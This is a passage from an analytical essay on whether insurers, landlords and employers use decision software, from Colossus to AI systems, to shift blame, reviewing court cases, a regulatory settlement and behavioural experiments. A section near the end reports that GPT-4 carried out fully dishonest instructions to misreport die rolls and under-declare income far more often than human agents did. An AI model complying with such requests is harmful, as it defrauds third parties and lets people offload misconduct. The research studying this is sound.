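Romano told Bartelme that applying Allstate's tuning to a newly acquired insurer would reduce payments by 57% around Charleston, South Carolina, and by 18% in the rest of the state. Allstate did not dispute his account, but said regulators had examined its tuning methods and found no violations of state law.

An adjuster could present the $8,000 as the product of thousands of medical rules and the company's own past settlements, and might not know that someone at head office had lowered the curve. But insurers did not always want to mention the program. Rob Dietz, a former adjuster at Farmers Insurance, told Bartelme that he had kept a memo instructing staff not to disclose their use of it. An insurer that hid the software from claimants could hardly blame it when dealing with them, so any cover it provided had to be mostly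 against blame from courts, regulators or superiors.

Bonnett argued that an insurer showed good faith in handling claims by using Colossus. Courts required more than that, and the software gave the most cover to insurers whose staff felt free to ignore it. Ryles (2007), in *Hazards of Relying on Computer Technology in Claim Settlements*, recounts *Meier v. Aetna* (1986), which involved a different program. The owner had insured a 1962 car for $5,000, the computer valued it at $2,000, and the adjuster offered $2,000 on that basis alone. At trial he admitted that he had no idea how the program had reached the figure, which weakened the insurer's case. In *Kosierowski v. Allstate* (1999), Colossus first valued a claim at no more than $13,824, but the adjuster valued it at $50,000 to $60,000 and offered $50,000 the same day. Claims Journal's *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*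 (2013) cites the case to show that judges look at whether the adjuster made an independent decision.

### Savings sold as consistency

Insurers bought Colossus mainly to save money. Romano and Hunter quote documents from a class action, including a slide headed "What does Colossus Really do?" whose first answer was "Lowers indemnity payouts". The vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), put average savings at 19.8%.

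The same documents show the vendor adapting its language to buyers' fear of blame. In one guide, it warned its consultants that senior managers at insurance companies disliked the word "savings", and suggested a vaguer term such as "consistency". In 2005 a CSC employee complained in an email that no client had spent millions "just to get consistent". The change in wording is some of the most direct evidence in any of these markets that a vendor responded to a wish for deniability, although it affected the sales pitch rather than the product. The vendor also protected itself by having customers sign an agreement that all tuning decisions were their own responsibility, much as SafeRent later told a court that landlords made the decisions.

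Insurers still wanted some kinds of records. Insurance Services Office, which sold a rival program, told potential customers that savings from Colossus fell from about 20% to between 1% and 7% as adjusters learned which answers produced a higher figure. It said its own program would log every attempt and alert the adjuster's supervisor. A rival's sales document is poor evidence of the size of the savings, but it indicates what the seller thought insurers would pay for. A buyer may want managers to be able to trace how staff use a system while keeping it opaque to everyone outside the company.

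### The Allstate settlement

In 2009 regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining Allstate's claims handling, focusing mainly on the Colossus program. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators". The examiners reviewed more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million claims, and interviewed over 40 current and former employees.

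The resulting agreement, which the Idaho order adopts, reports no "institutional issues involving underpayment of claims" and no evidence that Allstate required adjusters to settle at the program's figure. The regulators concluded that management needed to supervise the tuning more closely. They did not review individual claim files, so they made no finding about whether any particular person was underpaid. Romano and Hunter add that the examiners never interviewed Romano, who was in charge of the tuning.

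Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and paid $10 million, mostly to help regulators learn to examine such software. It also agreed to:

- tell claimants that it might use Colossus;
- stop rewarding adjusters for settling above or below the recommended value;
- make a manager at head office, rather than the vendor, responsible for each change to the tuning;
- archive the tuning reports, and have internal auditors check the process.

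These terms nearly make the tuning a traceable decision, but only for Allstate and the regulators. Claimants get a form letter that describes the program's recommendation as one of many factors. Romano and Hunter wanted claimants to receive the program's report on their own case, which would have let them check the injury codes.

The agreement also set a target that total payments should come as close as possible to total recommendations, with no more than half of the claims settling above the recommended figure. This would expose an insurer whose adjusters regularly had to pay more than the program recommended, but not one whose adjusters had followed low recommendations for years, because their settlements would be low too. The target measures whether payments match the software's recommendations, and an insurer can achieve that by changing either one.

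### How far the comparison with AI goes

The three markets have a common structure, which also fits many purchases of AI.

| Service | Who could punish the buyer | What was hard to check | Whose authority the buyer could cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness opinion | Shareholders, through the courts | What the company was worth | An investment bank |
| Pension consultant | Superiors or trustees | Whether a manager had skill or luck | A consultant with many large clients |
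| Colossus | Courts and insurance regulators | What an injury was worth | A program used across the industry |

Cover should be worth less if any of these conditions is missing. A buyer doesn't need an outside authority to defend a choice that no one will question or whose quality is obvious.

Fairness opinions support the claim that buyers will pay for cover, but they give no reason to think that buyers prefer systems that hide who decided, which is the point that matters most for responsibility diffusion. A fairness opinion names the bank that wrote it, and the board keeps it to prove that it took care. It reduces the directors' risk of blame by adding to the record of the decision, and everyone still knows that the board approved the sale. Colossus is better evidence of that preference, since its tuning was hidden from claimants, but insurers could have bought it for the savings alone.

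The people affected by AI decisions also often have less power than those in the older markets. Directors owe duties to the shareholders who might sue them. An employer usually owes a rejected applicant much less, and the applicant may never learn that software was involved. Injury claimants in the older markets were sometimes in a similar position. The Consumer Federation of America's *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* warns that another driver's insurer owes an injured person no duty of good faith. A buyer in that position has little blame to avoid, like the landlord whose refused tenant never complains.

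Banks and consultants have reputations, and a court can question them and a client can dismiss them. Part of what they sell is their willingness to take the blame if their advice proves wrong. An AI system can take over that role only if the people judging the buyer treat its advice as they would treat an expert's.

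## Experiments on whether delegating to a machine reduces blame

Economists have measured blame by letting people pay to punish whoever treated them unfairly. In some of these experiments, a decision maker could delegate an unfair choice to another person. The results give a benchmark for how much protection from blame a machine would have to offer.

### When a person takes the decision

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. The dictator could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. After the decision, one receiver, picked at random, could give up one point to deduct up to seven points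 from the other players.

Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points to punishment on average. When a dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the dictator lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating therefore reduced the dictator's punishment by about 70%, even though the dictator could have guaranteed a fair result.

Dictators took advantage of this, with 56% delegating when receivers could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. In a ten-round version, receivers did not become stricter with dictators who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

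Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold each player responsible according to how much that player raised the chance of the unfair result. Based on the players' actual choices, that chance was about 39% before anyone moved. Since 40% of the second players chose unfairly, a dictator who delegated raised the chance only from 39% to 40%, while a second player who then chose unfairly raised it from 40% to 100%. By this measure, the dictator bears about 2% of the responsibility. The receivers gave the dictator about a quarter of the two players' total punishment, so if they guessed the frequencies correctly, they blamed the dictator more for delegating than the measure implies.

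In a variant of the game, delegating removes the fair option, so the second player can choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers still punish the dictator less than for choosing an unfair split directly, and they punish the second player more than if the dictator had chosen. An employee whose software leaves only bad options is in a similar position, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone. The second player's extra punishment disappears, however, if that player only starts a random draw between the two splits.

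Using a go-between can also backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the dictator or a spokesperson announce a split that the dictator had already chosen. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the dictator and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokespeople's style of delivery.

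### When a die or a computer takes it

Unlike the second player in the Zurich experiment, a machine gains nothing from an unfair split and has no points to lose. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version closer to delegating to a machine, in which the dictator could leave the choice to a die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Dictators lost 4.64 points when they chose that split directly and 2.98 when the die produced it. Using the die reduced the punishment by about 36%, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a person.

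In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) ran a similar test with a computer to see whether companies can avoid blame by delegating to algorithms. An excuse from Lufthansa prompted the study. When its German fares jumped in 2017 after a rival airline went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

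Feier and colleagues had 149 subjects at a German university each solve ten picture puzzles. Each subject then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another person in the room for 76 subjects and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the session did, and showed subjects a chart of the agent's past performance. The result on one randomly drawn puzzle determined whether the other participant got a bonus.

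Before learning what had happened, the participant whose payment was at stake stated how much to add to or take from the decision maker's pay in each possible case, up to 40 units (€4). The averages were:

| Result | Available agent | Reward for using own answers | Reward for delegating | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Human | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.720 |
| Success | Machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 0.106 |
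| Failure | Human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Failure | Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if delegating made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the gap after a machine's failure is statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people could shift blame onto a machine but not onto another person.

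The evidence for that contrast is weak. Showing that the groups differ requires a test of the difference between their gaps, not just a significant gap in one group and an insignificant gap in the other. After a failure, delegating to a machine brought 4.43 extra units and delegating to a person brought 0.97. The published averages and p-values imply a p-value of roughly 0.2 for the difference of about 3.5 units, so chance could easily have produced it.

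Subjects may also have approved of using the machine. They gave 3.2 extra units for delegating to it after a success, not much less than the 4.4 they gave after a failure. If the machine's only effect were to reduce blame, they should have given little extra after a success. The average subject rewarded even failure, so "less blame" in this experiment means a larger reward.

The result for human agents seems to conflict with the Zurich experiment, in which a human go-between took most of the punishment. But the go-between in Zurich had chosen to profit at the receivers' expense, while the agent in Germany had only got a puzzle wrong. The German subjects also couldn't punish the agent, so they had no one else to take their annoyance out on.

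In the machine group 56.2% of subjects delegated, against 46.1% in the human group. The difference was not significant, so there is no clear evidence that subjects favored the machine as protection from blame. In both groups, those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, as someone trying to get the best result for the other participant would be.

An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that the experiment's impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, whatever the outcome, even though the computer copied human behaviour. Only about 27% of the subjects delegated to the computer.

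Kirchkamp and Strobel studied how much responsibility people feel for a decision they share. Two dictators each chose between a fair and an unfair split, and the unfair one took effect only if both chose it. In some groups a computer made one of the two choices, picking the unfair option as often as humans had in earlier sessions. The human dictators reported no less responsibility or guilt when they shared the decision with a computer than with a person, and they chose similar splits. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. The result changed so much between versions that it is a poor basis for claims in either direction.

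### When an algorithm discriminates

Money games leave out the suspicion of prejudice, which is much of what angers people about decisions on jobs and loans. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring. In the first, participants read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated job applicants from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story was based on Amazon's CV-screening algorithm, which the company later scrapped.

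Across the studies, participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or consider it legally liable. Employees of Norwegian technology firms reacted the same way, including those who said they knew more about AI. Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people's doubt that an algorithm can be prejudiced, which makes its decision look less like an expression of contempt.

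This is the most direct experimental support for the claim that a machine can protect the organisation that uses it. However, companies also got less praise when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. A company that expects more blame than praise would accept less of both, as would the legislators Fiorina describes.

How much the software protects its buyer from blame also depends on what people know about its origins. Participants were more outraged when the programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. A buyer who wanted to avoid blame would therefore do better with a vendor that had a good reputation or was unknown.

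Even the explanation about motive is in doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants judged an algorithm to be more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. The later result comes from a conference poster with few details, so it does not outweigh the eight earlier studies, seven of them preregistered. But it suggests that people have no settled view of what an algorithm's bias means.

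### When the machine explains itself

Most of these experiments compare a machine with a person. A buyer choosing between two AI systems needs to know how a system that explains its decisions compares with one that doesn't. Explanations presumably make it easier to hold people responsible, so a buyer who wants to avoid blame should prefer a system without them.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations generated by software after a decision, such as a statement that an applicant's income counted most, may make the software seem a fitting target for blame and draw attention away from the company that designed it. On one philosophical account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons on which they acted. Software that offers reasons can look as though it acted on them, so blaming it can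 seem appropriate.

Lima and colleagues also fear that some of the blame could fall on the person the decision affects. An explanation such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income" makes it seem that the applicant controlled the result, even if the advice is useless or the software would have refused the loan on other grounds. A company could exploit that impression. The researchers therefore prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly, together with binding regulation of developers.

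That paper reported no experiment, but three of its four authors then tested part of its argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). In three studies with 1,153 participants, simple explanations did not change how much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. These results don't support the hope that explanations restore human responsibility, or the fear that they remove it. However, Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its user.

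The content of the explanation made more difference. When the AI system gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more, but not the system. A buyer may therefore gain a good deal from hiding reasons that would look bad, though it gains nothing from hiding harmless ones. This gives a company a motive to prefer an opaque system if it suspects that the explanations would be embarrassing, or does not want to find out whether they would be.

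Blaming a machine also does not necessarily reduce the blame on people. Participants in these studies blamed both developers and users heavily. Only those who thought it made sense to blame an AI system blamed it about as much as they blamed the people involved. If someone can blame the software, the vendor and the landlord at once, adding a machine may give them another target without protecting anyone.

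### The employee beside the machine

Many organisations pair employees with software, and an employee in such a pair may take more of the blame for a mistake than one paired with another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,801 participants across four studies a story about a two-member team that processed bank loans. A human employee worked with either an AI system or another person. An audit found that the team had made a mistake but didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

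Participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system. In one study, observers gave a bank employee called Jo 64 points when Jo worked with AI and 55 with a colleague. People who imagined themselves in Jo's place gave themselves less responsibility, but their ratings rose by a similar amount, from 45 points with a colleague to 56 with AI, even though they could have blamed the machine.

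Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to choose what to do. Participants considered the AI system more constrained, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift in the study that measured it. Participants' views of how much of a mind the system had did not account for the shift. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which all used hypothetical stories about bank loans.

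These results are weaker evidence against the idea of cover than they first appear, because they compare the AI system with a human partner, not with working alone. Even with the AI system as a partner, 36 points of responsibility fell on someone or something other than Jo, which could not have happened if Jo had decided alone. The scale also included only the two team members, so participants couldn't blame the bank, the vendor or the executive who had bought the system.

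Employees may therefore take more blame while the company takes less, as in Bigman's hiring studies. That would appeal to a bank but not to its loan officers.

People may also divide credit between a user and a machine differently from blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their human users. Active assistants received more credit for good results than blame for bad ones, although people still thought of them mostly as tools. This is the opposite of what a user seeking protection from blame would want.

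If apparent autonomy matters, a vendor could change where responsibility seems to lie just by renaming its product. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study run mostly by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) staff, tested this with managers in finance and human resources. The managers had 20 minutes to check five documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone received the same documents, but the instructions attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI system.

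Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no significant average effect on any main outcome. With the "tool" label, managers assigned 59% of the accountability to themselves and 14% to the AI system. The label mattered only in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, as 23% of the managers in an initial survey said theirs did. In that group, calling the system an employee had these effects:

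- The manager's own share of accountability fell by about 9 percentage points, from 51%.
- The AI system's share rose by about 8 points, from 19%.
- The managers' accuracy in finding errors fell by about 16%.
- The proportion asking for another review, even when an unnecessary request would cost them money, rose by 22 points, from 50%.

The group is small, with fewer than 200 people across the three labels if 23% of those who finished the experiment also came from such organisations. Those organisations may differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size. Their draft is preliminary, and the experiment needs to be repeated with a larger sample of such organisations.

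BCG's public account of the study, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), presents the 9-point and 8-point shifts as results from a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning that they appeared in only one group. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, who called the requests for more review "passing the buck". Kropp also pointed out that an AI system cannot really be accountable, because nobody can fire it.

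The managers in this experiment were allocating responsibility for documents they had just reviewed themselves. The shift they perceived may be of little use to them if their superiors do not perceive it too. An "AI employee" might make managers feel less accountable and encourage carelessness without reducing how much others blame them.

### When blame moves

Delegation attracts little blame if nothing goes wrong. In Zurich, dictators who delegated lost only 0.24 points when the second player chose fairly. When harm does occur, the evidence is mixed on whether its size affects blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found about the same shift of blame towards the employee for a filing error as for falsified client finances, but Lima and colleagues found that people blamed users more when a decision seemed more harmful. Lima and colleagues also mention that people vandalised autonomous vehicles after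 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and that other researchers think the public overreacts to such crashes. Delegation that reduces blame in a story about job applicants may therefore not reduce it when somebody dies.

Earlier research reviewed by Lima and colleagues found that people blame a machine more when it seems to act on its own than when it depends on human input. There is little causal evidence for this, because Lima and colleagues tried without success to change how autonomous a system seemed, and the loan studies only measured perceived autonomy rather than varying it. If the pattern holds, describing software as making decisions gives a landlord more protection, while a vendor such as SafeRent would benefit from describing the same software as only making recommendations.

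The receivers in Zurich mostly did not blame dictators for choosing to delegate. In one version of the game, dictators could get the unfair split only by delegating, which made delegation look more suspicious. They lost 1.53 points after an unfair result, compared with 1.31 in the main game, but the difference was not significant. However, these dictators had only one possible delegate. A company that buys decision software chooses among vendors, sets thresholds and decides whether to hear appeals, and critics can blame it for each of those specific choices.

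Results may also depend on who is judging. The judges in Zurich and in the puzzle experiment had money at stake, while the participants who read about hiring or bank loans were bystanders. Gogoll and Uhl's impartial observers preferred people who delegated to humans, but the affected participants in the later puzzle experiment did not. The tasks also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of being a victim.

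None of these experiments involved a court. Bigman's participants read a short story and gave their opinion of a company's legal liability, whereas a judge can demand records and ask who set the cut-off. Some discrimination claims do not require proof of prejudice, so an algorithm's apparent lack of motive would not defeat them. Pointing to a program can even weaken a company's defence, as in *Meier v. Aetna*. A manager may care more about their superiors' opinion than the public's or a court's, but none of these experiments tested how superiors judge a manager who bought a system that failed.

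## Experiments on whether decision makers seek distance and avoid explanations

Nobody will buy a machine because it reduces blame unless decision makers want that protection. Researchers have looked for this wish in how people treat information and give instructions. Someone who wants protection may decline to learn a fact that would make a choice harder to justify, or may give a vague instruction that doesn't mention the harmful result.

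### Choosing not to know

Willful ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would make a preferred action harder to justify. The standard experiment is from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). A participant chose between option A, which paid the participant $6, and option B, which paid $5. A second person's payment depended on that choice and on which of two versions of the game had been selected at random. In one version, the second person got $1 under A and $5 under B, so the participant could give up $1 to get the other person $4 more. In the other version, A was better for both. Participants could click a button for free to find out which version they were playing.

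Larson and Capra (2009) report the original results alongside their own in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. When participants had to see that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74% chose the fair option. When they could avoid finding out, only 37% of those whose interests conflicted chose it. Overall, 44% of participants never clicked the button to find out.

Larson and Capra suspected that people might stay ignorant only because they didn't bother to click. They had students open one of two folders, one labelled as revealing the other person's payoffs and the other as not revealing them, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% chose not to find out, although only 27 students made decisions in the whole experiment.

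Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, pooled 14 studies and found that 45% of 3,332 participants avoided information about payoffs. The rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies, and small details of the screen had large effects. Avoidance fell sharply when the software showed the payoffs by default and let participants opt out. In one study, it also fell when participants chose whether to see the payoffs on a separate screen from the one where they divided the money. Users may therefore rarely read explanations that a vendor puts behind an extra tab, regardless of what the vendor or the users intended.

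People also avoid information for reasons unrelated to guilt. To measure how much those reasons matter, Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a version of the experiment in which the decision maker's payment went to a stranger. Participants in that version could not act selfishly and so needed no excuse, yet many still did not look at the information. From four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler concluded that image concerns explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. Laziness, inattention, confusion and a dislike of choosing between other people may explain much of the rest. If the same proportions held in Grossman and Hua's pooled sample, about 9% to 15% of participants would have stayed ignorant to protect their image.

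Since participants in this kind of game are usually anonymous, they are mostly protecting their own view of themselves. A buyer who wants protection from blame worries about what a court, a superior or a journalist will think. These two concerns can lead to different behaviour. A manager with a troubled conscience would rather not know that a scoring system penalises women, while a manager who fears only a lawsuit might want to know but leave no record of having asked.

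### Loan officers who skip the explanation

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) applied the idea to lending. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They considered real requests for $10,000 from pairs of unemployed borrowers and saw details such as income, race, gender and family size. An AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the system and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

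Chan separated the prediction from the explanation, so participants could take the risk score and decline to see how the system had reached it. He also varied the pay. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others got a dollar if the loan was repaid.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. This difference alone is weak evidence of willful ignorance, because an explanation takes longer to read than a score, and participants who have just seen risks of under 10% and over 90% may feel they need nothing more.

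Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the score than those whose bonus did not, but also more likely to skip the explanation. The difference in skipping was 8.8 percentage points, according to Altiorem. It was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the system for fairness.

When Chan then removed the borrowers' demographic details, the difference between the pay groups almost disappeared. The repayment bonus therefore put people off only those explanations that might show discrimination. In his preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned to replace race and gender with whether the borrowers' phone numbers were odd or even.

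When the explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, even though that meant overriding the more profitable recommendation. Participants who wanted the bonus therefore had a practical reason to avoid the explanation.

A less suspicious reading of the same pattern is that participants set on earning the bonus may skip the explanation because it would not change their decision. Exley and Kessler make this point about selfish players in the original game. Participants with a fixed bonus could correct an unfair score without losing money, so they had more use for an explanation that mentioned race. Neither group had much use for an explanation about phone numbers. A version in which the repayment bonus went to a stranger would help distinguish the two readings.

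Even if willful ignorance explains the whole difference, it changed the behaviour of only about one participant in ten. About half of all participants skipped the explanation, and most of them would probably have skipped it whatever their pay.

Chan also had participants judge other people's decisions and let them reduce another participant's bonus at a small cost to themselves. Altiorem reports that they deducted 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the score. Observers apparently treated choosing not to know as a fault in itself. Earlier work reviewed by Grossman and Hua found that ignorance can protect people from blame, so the protection may depend on how observers interpret the choice.

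If observers punish people for looking away, a loan officer gains little by skipping an explanation that everyone knows was available, especially if the software logs who opened it. If the software provides no explanations, the officer has none to skip, so someone who expected trouble would do better to buy such software than to ignore explanations later. Chan's participants did not choose the lender's system, so his experiment does not test whether buyers plan ahead in this way.

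### When people undervalue an explanation by mistake

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI system labelled high risk. They stated the most they would pay for an explanation that would tell them whether the label was due to a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Chan used a standard procedure in which buyers get the item only if a randomly drawn price is no higher than their stated maximum. They pay the drawn price, so they gain nothing by misstating their maximum.

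Participants then learned, at no cost, that the borrower had spent the two years earning a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now disregard the label if the system had marked the borrower down for the gap, but not if it had relied on something else. They needed the explanation to know which was the case.

The amount people would pay fell by 25.6%, when it should have risen. Perhaps they felt they now knew enough about the gap. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

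A company that refuses to pay extra for explanations may be making the same mistake. Metropolitan, for example, had references showing that Mary Louis had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The company could have learned from an explanation of her score whether the references addressed the main factor counting against her. But a manager could easily have thought that the references made an explanation unnecessary, or that an explanation would make the references unnecessary.

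Training offers a way to tell this mistake from a wish for cover. Showing buyers how to use explanations should increase demand among those who had merely misjudged their value. It should not increase demand among buyers who want cover, and might even reduce it by showing them how much explanations can reveal.

### Cheating without saying so

People can also distance themselves from a bad result by never asking for it directly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

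In the basic task, each participant watched ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. Those who used the machine instructed it in one of three ways.

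| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Specified the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| Goal setting | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

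The figures cover this study and a second one with very similar results. The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because explicit rules leave no room for ambiguity. To cheat, a participant had to tell the machine, for example, to report a 6 after a roll of 1. Some people evidently found it easier to tell a machine to lie than to lie themselves. Honesty fell much further when participants no longer had to spell out the lie and could, for example, turn a dial towards profit instead.

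This is the closest test of how interface design alters conduct. Participants were randomly assigned to interfaces that differed mainly in how explicitly people had to state what they wanted, while the task and the pay stayed the same. Software designers also choose how explicit users must be. A tenant-screening product could require a landlord to write down which applicants to refuse, or it could offer a dial between "fill vacancies" and "minimise losses". If the landlord behaved like these participants, the dial would lead to refusals that the landlord would have hesitated to order in writing.

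Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the result. Köbis and colleagues changed the labels on the dial so that neither end mentioned accuracy, and found the same pattern. They also tested a separate group and found that people generally knew what a machine would do after training on each set of examples. Sorting people into honest and dishonest could exaggerate the difference, because a dial makes small compromises easy, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

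The second study came closer to measuring demand because some of its 801 participants could choose between using the machine and reporting the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more of them would choose the machine when its interface let them give vague instructions. About half chose it whichever interface they got, although the vague interface led to more cheating among the people who used it.

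This counts against the idea that people seek out deniability, though each participant saw only one interface and so couldn't compare a dial with a list of explicit rules, as a buyer might compare two products. In later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing a record of its past reports, which is more like shopping for a product. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But they chose knowing how the agents had behaved. They wanted the money and showed no particular preference for an agent whose methods they could not see.

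### A machine that doesn't refuse

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, which let them compare machine and human agents. In the die-roll task, participants asked for about the same amount of cheating from both. In a tax game, where undeclared income reduced a payment to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

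According to the Max Planck Institute, human agents in the die-roll task obeyed fully dishonest instructions only 42% of the time, even though obeying would earn them a bonus. GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In the tax game, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. Much newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the AI rates may be out of date. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions.

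A manager who wants something improper done may therefore value software because it obeys, without caring whether it reduces blame. An employee who refuses is an obstacle and may also become a witness. Software removes the obstacle, but Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager worried about that evidence would also want the logs deleted, but participants in these experiments had no chance to ask for that.

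### Firing, promoting and passing the decision on

If people use software to avoid unpleasant responsibility, they should be more willing to hand over dismissals than promotions. Maasland and Weißmüller tested this in *Blame the Machine?* (2022) with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being a company's chief information officer and predicted the performance of ten software engineers. About half learned that the best-rated employees would be promoted, and the rest that the worst-rated would lose their jobs. All participants could leave the predictions to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were.

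Only 23% delegated the decision. The share was 25.0% for dismissals and 20.6% for promotions, a difference of 4.4 points that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.37). The main test did not support the hypothesis that people delegate dismissals more often than promotions, although the abstract mentions a "tendency" to delegate dismissals. The test did not rule out a moderate effect either, because the odds of delegating a dismissal could plausibly have been anywhere from about 30% lower than the odds of delegating a promotion to more than twice as high.

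Trying out the algorithm had a larger effect. Some participants first completed ten practice rounds in which they saw its predictions beside the employees' actual scores. Of these, 15% delegated, compared with 30% of those who had not seen it make mistakes. Confidence in the algorithm also strongly predicted delegation. Both results are consistent with people caring about accuracy, even if they judge machines too harshly. A few errors should matter less to someone who mainly wants something to blame, unless the errors would make the algorithm look like a poor choice.

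However, the experiment gave participants little need for a scapegoat. No real employee lost a job, no superior reviewed the predictions, and participants were competing for gift vouchers. A manager who has to face a dismissed colleague might behave differently. Still, the result is consistent with other research. Feier and colleagues found no significant preference for delegating to a machine over a person, and they cite several experiments in which people were reluctant to let algorithms make decisions that affected others.

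### Whether advice makes people feel less responsible

A person might also use AI advice to feel less responsible, regardless of what others think. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens its users' sense of responsibility. But in loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants accepted more responsibility when working with an AI partner, even when the team's mistake had led to complaints of discriminatory lending.

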